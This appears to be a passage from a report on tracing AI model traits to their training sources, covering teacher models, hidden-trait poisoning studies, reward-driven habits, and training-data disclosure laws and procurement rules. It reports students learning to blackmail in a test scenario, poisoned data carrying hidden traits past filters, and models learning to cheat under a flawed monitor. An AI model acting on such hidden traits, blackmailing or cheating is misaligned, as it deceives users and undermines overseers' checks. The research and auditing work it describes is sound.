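*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a Google DeepMind paper, found the same difference between deleting training data and replacing it. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, using either responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the responses Ai2 had originally used, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses learned to blackmail in the test scenario and to doubt that the year was 2026. The model trained on the original responses did both to a lesser extent. The prompts were identical, so the difference came from the teacher.

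They then varied the teacher on selected prompts only. The choice of teacher on the 540 prompts where either teacher role-played was enough to determine whether the student blackmailed, and the choice on the 734 prompts where either mentioned a date did the same for date confusion. Replacing Gemini's responses on those prompts with the other teacher's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because after deletion the student still infers how to behave from Gemini's other responses, while replacement gives it a different example to follow. The researchers can't tell whether those other responses contain milder versions of the trait or suggest a whole character that includes it.

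A removal test would therefore have made these examples seem unimportant, even though a replacement test shows that they matter. Because the two tests measure different effects, a developer who wants to know whether a teacher caused a disposition should keep the prompts and change the teacher.

### Recovering a hidden trait with GradDiff

These experiments started from a known trait, but a buyer or auditor may have only a dataset and a suspicion that something is wrong with it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a hard version of this problem by adapting subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. The trait survived filtering and passed between different models, even after another model had paraphrased every response. Conmy questions whether the filters caught everything, since a response can hint at London by mentioning rain or fish and chips.

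*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether an investigator could identify the trait without knowing it in advance. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post, gives the results. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. The teacher had been set to favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK, and each of 4,000 poisoned responses had a clean counterpart.

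The GradDiff method compares gradients to look for what distinguishes the poisoned data, and describes it with labelled features. For the four favoured subjects, the labels pointed to US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. The labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less obviously connected to the subjects.

GradDiff recovered the theme but not the full disposition. A reader can't tell from a label such as "US politics" that the model admires Reagan, or even that Reagan is involved. The label for British spelling also suggests that some of the supposedly hidden signal was visible in the text, which supports Conmy's doubt about the filters.

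The researchers also tried to remove the trait by replacing poisoned responses with their clean counterparts. They compared several ways of choosing which responses to replace, including MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, and SwapMagic, a new method designed for replacements. They then did the reverse, putting poisoned responses into a clean dataset. In both tests, they measured how often the student mentioned the favoured subject.

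| How the researchers chose responses | 1% of poisoned responses made clean | 50% of clean responses made poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% | not given |
| Random | 61% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

Some responses evidently have much more effect than others. A random half of the poisoned data had no effect, while a well-chosen half had as much effect as the full set. The LLM judge easily found risky financial advice in the earlier filtering test, but it did little better than chance here when it could replace only 1% of the responses.

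In practice, investigators would rarely have a clean counterpart for every response. They could have another model answer the same prompts, but its answers would differ in many ways unrelated to the trait. The methods were also slow and expensive. Rosser and colleagues describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, and their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative, so there is no good evidence yet that GradDiff would work on data like Conmy's.

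It may be easier to look for the trait in the trained model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that comparing activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Shone and Dunlap compare a fine-tuned model's individual neurons with those of its base model, including in models with subliminally learned traits (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). Both approaches need the weights from before fine-tuning. They can show what a model learned, but an investigator would still have to find the data responsible.

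### When the cause is a score

In reinforcement learning, what the developer supplies is a score for each of the model's own answers. In a common form of the method, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $r$ is the answer's score, $b$ is the average score for answers to that prompt, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the answer. The gradient is the same one that supervised fine-tuning would use to imitate the answer. The score sets the strength and direction of the push, so answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

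A slight, unintended preference in the scores can have a large effect. A bonus of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of a behaviour by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, according to the formula given earlier for the ideal result of this training. Suppose a model uses an odd metaphor in one answer in 10,000, a grader gives such answers an extra 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the metaphor appears in roughly 1.5% of answers.

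To determine reliably how the model would have behaved under a different scoring rule, the developer must repeat the training from the same starting model with the same prompts and a changed reward. If the developer has saved the model's answers and their scores, a check that takes much less compute is to compare, for each prompt, the scores of answers that show the behaviour with the scores of answers that don't. A consistent gap shows that the reward favours the behaviour or something correlated with it.

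*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a student through the scores of a language model judge. The experiment trains students under different judges and separates the change that all the judges produce from the change that depends on which judge gave the scores. An investigator may therefore need to trace the judge's training as well.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

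OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed account of such a trace from a commercial developer. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used these words even more, mostly in metaphors.

The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This alone didn't show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language.

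OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure does not measure how much higher the scores were.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

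The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures also got into later training data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It describes a loop in which a reward encourages a habit, the model's answers display it, and developers train the model further on those answers. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could correctly identify text from which the model learned the habit and still miss the reward that led to that text.

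OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. The explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence agree, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only the reward changed. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to trace because a program can count them. Tracing excessive caution would require a judge to decide which answers are too cautious, and that judge might share the grader's errors.

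Filtering the model's answers is a weaker remedy than correcting the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) tested rewards that accidentally encouraged cheating, with a monitor that made systematic mistakes. Filtering out or penalising the answers the monitor flagged didn't stop models from learning to cheat. Confining what the model learned from those answers to a separate set of weights, then deleting those weights, worked better.

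A trait can enter a model before reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It reports that the two were remarkably similar on tests that included unnecessary refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. But a teacher model may have acquired a trait through its own reinforcement learning, then passed it on through the responses used for fine-tuning.

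### What a record of these sources would need

The provenance record for each model-written dataset should list the teacher, its exact version, its base model and its system prompt. The system prompt matters because the teacher that favored owls was an ordinary model with an added instruction. The record should also include the prompts the teacher answered and identify the answers the developer deleted, rewrote or replaced.

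Documentation of reinforcement learning should list every scoring rule and grader, each grader's version and instructions, the prompts each reward applied to, and each reward's weight. A sample of the model's answers, with the separate scores for each, would let an investigator repeat OpenAI's comparison. Even Olmo 3's unusually open release lacks the model's answers from reinforcement learning.

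The record also has to show how these sources are connected. For GPT-5.5, that would mean linking the fine-tuning data to the earlier models that wrote it and to the rewards used to train those models. The proportions of the data mix matter too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect alone could create a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean, contrasting data. An auditor who checked each dataset separately would miss this.

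Outsiders can detect an undocumented teacher model only indirectly. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that AI models asked to identify a text's author sometimes attribute the writing of new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI. This is consistent with reports of distillation, but the open-weight models could also have picked up a similar style from web text written by Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

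## Training-data records and how far they can be checked

OpenAI traced its model's habit of mentioning goblins by comparing the reward scores of the model's answers, and only the company had those scores. None of the standard formats for documenting training data has a field for them. The formats do cover sources, labelling and model-written text, which can help an investigator decide where to look if the developer fills them in properly.

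### Datasheets, inventories and California's law

The datasheet is the oldest of these formats. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the people who made a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, give similar information in a more structured summary. Both formats are voluntary.

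A datasheet's answers about labelling are the most useful for tracing refusals. A datasheet for safety comparisons might show that raters were told to prefer a refusal whenever a question mentioned medication, which would be a strong clue to why a model won't discuss painkillers. For political lean, the answers about contents matter more, such as how much news text came from each outlet. But a datasheet need not record which models trained on the dataset, at what stage or in what proportion. The training stage can reverse the data's effect, as it did with Olmo 3's preferred answers.

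An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's version, datasets, software and parent models, adapted from the component lists that software suppliers give their customers. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. SPDX can record that a model was trained on a given dataset, and it has a field for known bias. An entry can also include a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. With the hash, a customer can later confirm that the dataset a developer hands over is the one it listed, but not that the developer trained on it. Use of these formats is voluntary unless a customer makes one a condition of sale.

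Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, the types of label in any labelled data, the purpose of any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The types of label could reveal that a developer trained on human preferences, and the purpose of the processing could reveal a filter for toxic or political text. But a developer can answer most of these points in a sentence, and the law sets no penalty of its own and creates no system for checking the answers.

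### The European template

The European Union's AI Act demands more. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-source one, must publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment. Several of its fields could help to trace a disposition:

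- the name of each large public dataset, meaning one that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind
- the web domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all domains scraped
- whether the developer trained on data from its users
- the models that generated synthetic data, including teacher models and models that gave feedback in reinforcement learning
- other data, such as datasets labelled by people the developer hired

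A full list of domains would show which newspapers and forums a model had learned from, and the names of teacher models would show where to look for inherited traits.

However, the form's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the European Commission deliberately left out much of what an investigator of dispositions would need. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They tick one of three very broad ranges for the total amount of each type of data, such as text, images, audio and video. The Commission also aimed to keep the "precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" confidential. The section on filtering covers illegal content but not other choices about which data to keep, so a developer that dropped every partisan website would not have to mention it there.

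Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, criticizes the European and Californian laws more broadly, arguing that disclosure won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales that shape their systems stay hidden. This is especially true of refusals, because two developers could buy the same prompts, give their raters opposite instructions, and publish identical descriptions of the data.

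Developers have had to publish a summary for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

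### GPT-6 Astra's summary, line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dates from 2 September, the day before the model's European launch. These are its main entries on the training data:

| Field | OpenAI's entry | Value for tracing refusals or political lean |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range | None |
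| Languages | Many, with "strong English coverage" | A weak hint about whose politics dominate |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Little, because Common Crawl is a general copy of the web |
| Licensed and private data | Partnerships covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | None |
| Main web domains | Kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites | Little without names |
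| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | A possible source of flattery |
| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and of unnamed internal and third-party models | Three named models that could have passed on traits |
| Other data | Material created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals | Little without their instructions |
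| Filtering | Removal of illegal content, and filters for "quality and safety" | Shows that filters exist, but not what they remove |

The best clue to the source of GPT-6 Astra's refusals is the word "safety" in OpenAI's list of purposes for which specialised internal and third-party models may have generated training examples. Some of the refusals may therefore come from examples that another model wrote. A reader can't tell which model wrote them, how many it wrote, or whether they taught GPT-6 Astra to refuse more or less. Olmo 3's documentation, by comparison, gives the number of safety prompts and names the model that answered them.

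Political lean is even harder to investigate. The template calls for a list of domain names, but OpenAI gives only kinds of site. OpenAI may defend its answer by pointing out that the Commission's notice also describes this entry as a summary in narrative form. OpenAI does not mention news sites, although they could fall under "general-interest" or "region-specific". Even a complete list might not explain the model's lean, since Rosser and Lee's version of Olmo 3 showed a political lean after fine-tuning on coding problems alone.

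The named teacher models are the most informative entry. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the goblins, so a reader who noticed similar metaphors in GPT-6 Astra would have good reason to suspect GPT-5.5 as the source. Tracing the source further is difficult. The template calls for links to the teachers' own summaries where available, but OpenAI provides none. GPT-5.6 also comes in several versions, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, has a summary for the version called Luna but none for Terra or Sol. Hohensinner and colleagues warn more generally that training a model on another model's output adds a second layer of uncertainty about the data.

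OpenAI says its web data collection began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015. The early data may come from someone else's collection, or the date may be a mistake. Web collection ended in May 2026, but the newest training data of any kind date from 6 August, four weeks before the launch. The later data may well be post-training data, which would make them especially relevant to refusals, but we can only guess what they contain.

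The summary does not cover mixing proportions, preference pairs, labelling instructions, graders or rewards. The law permits some of these gaps, since the Commission chose not to require proportions and its form has no field for labelling instructions or reward rules. The other gaps depend on how OpenAI interpreted the form. AI feedback in reinforcement learning belongs under synthetic data, and human-labelled datasets belong under other data, yet neither entry mentions preferences or reinforcement learning. OpenAI also applies the same disclosures to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, so the summary might not change even if a later release began to refuse more medical questions.

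### How much developers disclose

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish took effect, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but did find four labelled summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They graded these five documents on 242 points, covering how complete and clear the information was and how easily people could use it. The Phi-4 document scored lowest. Under a question about training on public data, Microsoft had written that it follows the laws on personal information.

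By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that it could find. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency, whereas Apertus, a public Swiss model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Enforcement seems to have made the large companies publish summaries, but without much detail.

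These grades reflect how well a developer has filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the model. A developer could get top marks without revealing anything about why its model refuses requests. Bria AI's image generator got a B+ and an A in Blankvoort and colleagues' original assessment partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little.

The state-owned German company Bundesdruckerei scored language models more broadly, as a guide for public administrations. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, checked the public documentation of 39 models against 21 questions, most of them based on the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Each answer was worth up to two points, and the models averaged 26.9 out of 42. They averaged 48.4% of the available points on training and data, one of the weakest areas. Only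 seven models had full documentation of how their developers curated the data, and about half had none on measures against unsuitable data.

Models from companies that had signed the code averaged 27.6 points, compared with 26.3 for the others. This lead comes from a question on whether the company has signed, which gives every signatory two points. On the other 20 questions, signatories averaged about 25.6 and the rest still averaged 26.3. Signatories also scored lower on training and data, with 45.1% compared with 51.2%.

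The comparison can't show that signing makes companies more secretive. Dalerci and colleagues point out that the non-signatories include more developers who release their weights, and these developers usually publish more documentation. All 18 signatory models also come from four companies, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are older than the code. But a buyer can't treat a signature as evidence of good records.

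Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies instead of models, shows a similar pattern. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had revised their questions between editions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. Training data was again among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

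### Tools that link an answer to a source

Even with a complete list of sources, an investigator still has to work out which of them led to a given answer. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, does this by matching text word for word. It takes an answer from one of Ai2's models, finds long passages that also occur in the training data, drops those made up of common words, and displays the documents that contain the rest. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because Ai2 has indexed the data in advance.

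A match in OLMoTrace proves that a passage was in the training data, which most published records cannot do. The match does not prove that the passage influenced the answer, and the tool's developers warn against interpreting it that way. The tool is especially poorly suited to explaining refusals. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" may occur in thousands of documents, and finding it does not explain why the model refused one request and not another. If reinforcement learning caused the refusal, there may be no matching text at all. The tool also works only for models whose developers publish their training data.

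In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier look for the document that supports an answer, even if the wording differs. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects so they would know the right source for each question. They also wrote decoys that cover the same subject but lack the facts needed for the answer, so a method that only matches topics will often choose a decoy.

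Across nine open-weight models, the best standard search method put the right article in its top ten 35.0% of the time. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model that raised this to 52.2%. Checking whether an article supports a model's output is a stricter test than checking for similar wording, but it doesn't show that the article caused the output, because many other documents may state the same fact. The method is also built for facts, and a disposition such as a flattering tone has no supporting document in the way that a date does.

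DebugLM builds the record into the model itself. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each dataset a tag and train the model on every example in two forms. In the ordinary form, the model learns to give response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the other, a special trigger precedes the prompt, and the model learns to add the dataset's tag $z_s$ after the response. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(y,z_s\mid \text{trigger},x),$$

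where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\beta$ sets how much the tags count. Afterwards, a developer can add the trigger to any prompt and read off the tag.

Mo and colleagues tested two models with about 8 billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations, facts about invented authors and questions on hazardous knowledge. They used four datasets for fine-tuning and the fifth for reinforcement learning. On new examples from the same datasets, the tags were right about 96% of the time. The developer can also make the model refuse questions related to a dataset by putting that dataset's tag in the prompt. This worked nearly every time and caused almost no refusals of questions from the other four.

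There is only weak evidence that the tags reflect where the model learned something. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, trained to guess which dataset an answer belonged to, was right about 98% of the time without any access to the larger model, so recognising the kind of text is enough to produce the right tag. Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM relies on more than style because it still worked after they turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, a change that made several rival methods fail. But the subject of a question is still obvious in multiple-choice form.

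The tags are therefore best read as evidence of resemblance, since only retraining without a dataset could show what that dataset caused. The five datasets also differ from one another far more than the sources of a real disposition do. When sources overlap, as A and B do in the earlier example, the model might reasonably give either tag.

### Whether the record is true

The grades and scores above measure what developers have written down, and official checks may not go much further. The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular content was used in training. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, although it can now demand access to models. Mätzler notes that the office has also opened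 a channel for whistleblowers. This may be the most realistic check for unlisted data, because employees know what went into a model.

Researchers have proposed technical checks that depend less on trust. An outsider would want to know whether the listed data went into the model and whether any unlisted data did too. Finding unlisted data is much harder because the outsider has to guess what to look for.

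### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was among them. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so testers usually compare the loss with that of another model, or with the loss on similar texts that can't have been in the training data. They need the text and the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and many commercial services do not provide those probabilities.

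Tests of whether a text was in the training data are weak for large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several on models with public pretraining data and found that most did barely better than guessing. Most texts had appeared only about once in training, among a huge number of others, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it.

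A test that works slightly better than chance can still mislead an auditor. Suppose a test flags 5% of the documents that a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't. If an auditor runs the test on 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, it will flag about five of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents will not have been in the training data.

Pooling many documents from one source helps because random errors average out. But the comparison texts must match the source in every way except whether the model was trained on them. If an auditor compares a newspaper's old articles with ones it published after training ended, the model may predict the old articles better because other documents in its training data covered the same events.

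Oren and colleagues found a way round this problem in 2023, in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. It works for datasets whose published order is arbitrary, such as a list of test questions. A model that has never seen the list has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. The tester computes the probability of the list in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order comes out on top, the chance of that happening with a model that never saw the list is

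$$\frac{1}{99+1}=1\%.$$

This gives a firm limit on false positives, which ordinary membership tests lack. But it misses any dataset that the developer shuffled before training, as is routine in fine-tuning.

All these tests require the outsider to have the suspected text. Outsiders can get a newspaper archive or a public collection of safety prompts, but not a company's private preference data, which may matter most for refusals. A negative result doesn't rule out that the model trained on the text, because the test may be too weak. Even a positive result shows only that the model trained on the text, not that the text changed how it behaves.

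### Proof of training data

A cooperative developer can offer much stronger evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol called proof-of-training-data. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the exact data, their order, the code and the random seeds. It publishes hashes of these records so that it can't change them later. A verifier then chooses some segments of training between consecutive checkpoints, reruns them, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

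Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as training the model, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Suppose the run has 100 stretches and the verifier repeats five at random. If the developer secretly used extra data in ten stretches, the verifier has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 5% chance if the developer did so in a single stretch.

To make cheating harder, Choi and colleagues add a test that takes much less compute. A model usually does better on text it has just trained on than on text it will reach later. The verifier can measure each checkpoint's loss on the listed data and check whether the improvement appears at the right time. If the developer lists data it never used, the improvement will be missing.

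Verification is weakest at detecting small, unlisted additions to the training data. Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so two runs of the same training rarely end with identical weights. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a developer might hide a little extra training within them. This matters especially for refusals, because a few hundred examples can be enough to teach them.

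Developers add most safety data in post-training, which is much shorter than pretraining. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, repeating all training after the base stages would cost around $440,000 if cost is proportional to time. A regulator or a large customer could afford that, and it would check the whole of the stages where the model most likely learned to refuse.

The protocol still requires the developer to have kept records from the start and to show its data and weights to someone. It verifies what text the model trained on, but not where that text came from. If a developer claims that its staff wrote 10,000 refusals that came from a competitor's model, the hashes and any repeated stretches of training will still match the records.

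### Proofs for attribution scores

A developer might also publish attribution scores, for example to show that a disputed dataset had little effect on its model's political answers. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt the scores, but few could afford to recompute them.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) addresses this problem with an interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier by answering a series of questions. The developer is the prover, and the attribution scores are meant to predict how the model would behave if it were trained on different subsets of its data.

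A verifier could retrain a few models on random subsets and measure the predictions' error. But a large error might mean either that the developer cheated or that no set of scores could do better. The protocol therefore compares the scores with the best possible ones. If the developer is honest, the verifier will almost certainly accept scores whose average squared error is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. If the developer cheats, the verifier will almost certainly either detect it or still get good scores. The number of retrainings needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

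This guarantee is expensive to obtain for large models. With a margin of 0.01, the verifier would need on the order of 100 retrainings. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, 100 retrainings on half the data would cost about $138 million. The verifier also needs the training data and a way to retrain the model, which only the developer can provide for a commercial system.

The protocol certifies only that the scores are close to the best that can be achieved by giving each example one score and adding the scores up. Such scores can still mislead where sources overlap, so a developer could pass the test honestly with scores that make an important dataset look unimportant.

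## What government buyers ask suppliers to disclose

A government has more leverage over suppliers than the public does because it can refuse to buy a model that isn't documented. The US federal government has started to use this leverage, mainly because it wants models without a political lean. Under its rules, it asks suppliers how a model behaves and how they test it, but asks for hardly any information about the training data.

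President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to do this in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

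### Two principles and a question of intent

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency can test for most of this by asking the model questions.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, is harder to apply. It requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and it forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

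A developer who told its raters to prefer left-wing answers would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a developer breaks it when a model picks up a lean by accident, as Rosser and Lee's small version of Olmo 3 did after fine-tuning on coding problems alone. An agency might still object that the model isn't neutral, but it couldn't show intent from the model's answers. It would need the instructions to raters, the graders' prompts and the reward rules.

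### What agencies must ask for, and what they may ask for

Agencies must request four things from anyone offering a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system "and/or" data cards, which are short documents describing a model, the product built on it or its data
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may ask further questions. These are the ones Vought lists under pre-training and post-training:

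| Optional question | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Actions affecting how factual and well grounded the outputs are | Training aimed at accuracy, though not necessarily the data used |
| System prompts, especially for uncertain or disputed subjects | Whether a hedge or refusal comes from standing instructions |
| Types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict | Which refusals may come from outside the model |
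| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) for bias | Which kinds of bias the developer looked for |
| Training or development outside the United States, by activity and country | Where to look for foreign influence |
| Changes made to comply with another government's regulations | A possible cause of refusals on particular subjects |

Agencies may also ask for the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, such as tests using pairs of matching prompts on political topics. If the supplier is a reseller, agencies may ask what it has added to the developer's model, including any fine-tuning.

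No item on either list requires the supplier to name its data sources. A data card could name them, but a supplier can offer a model card instead, and Vought notes that few suppliers produce all three kinds of card. One optional item mentions "provenance", but it refers to product features that cite sources for an answer, not to training data. The optional questions are only examples, so an agency could ask for data sources if it thought they were directly relevant to the principles.

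The lists also omit teacher models. A US company could fine-tune a model domestically on answers written by a Chinese model, and the question about foreign training would probably not cover it. In Conmy's experiment, a Llama model learned to deny documented facts by training on a Qwen model's answers.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing suppliers to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". This is understandable because leaked weights can't be recalled. But without the weights, an agency can't use trait directions or influence functions itself. It also can't run the model without its filters to see which refusals remain.

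The memorandum applies to new purchases. Agencies should also change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", before using any option to extend them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to follow the guidance there too. Models acquired under a free, open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should check them against the principles before use. The memorandum lapses after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

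### The first draft of a standard clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so its standard terms affect much of the government. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for all contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (552.239-7001). The draft is mostly about protecting government data, but it also directly addresses refusals.

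Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a filter or delete an instruction, but could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training. To enforce the term, an agency would have had to find out whether a refusal came from a filter, an instruction or training, and the draft did not explain how.

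The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* links this wording to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. After Anthropic objected to a similar condition, the government designated it a supply chain risk, and GSA removed the company from its contract programmes.

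Suppliers would have had to provide, on request, existing commercial documentation on topics including the system's decision-making processes, its known biases and their own methods of testing for political bias. The list was broader than the memorandum's minimum, but neither included training data sources.

### A ban on biased data selection, briefly

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and removed a reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. It also stated that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

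The June draft addressed training data more directly than any other version in one respect. It forbade contractors to intentionally embed partisan judgments in a model through "methods such as training data selection", as quoted in comments to GSA by the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies. But a developer may well regard its choice of training data as a trade secret, and the government would then have no clear right to the records that would show whether the developer had broken the ban.

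Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and removes most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles".

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products with a language model as a material feature, if they handle government data |
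| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the two principles | Follow the principles; no partisan judgments embedded through data selection | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of shutting a system down | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, after written notice | At most 25% of the affected order |

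### The clause in force since October

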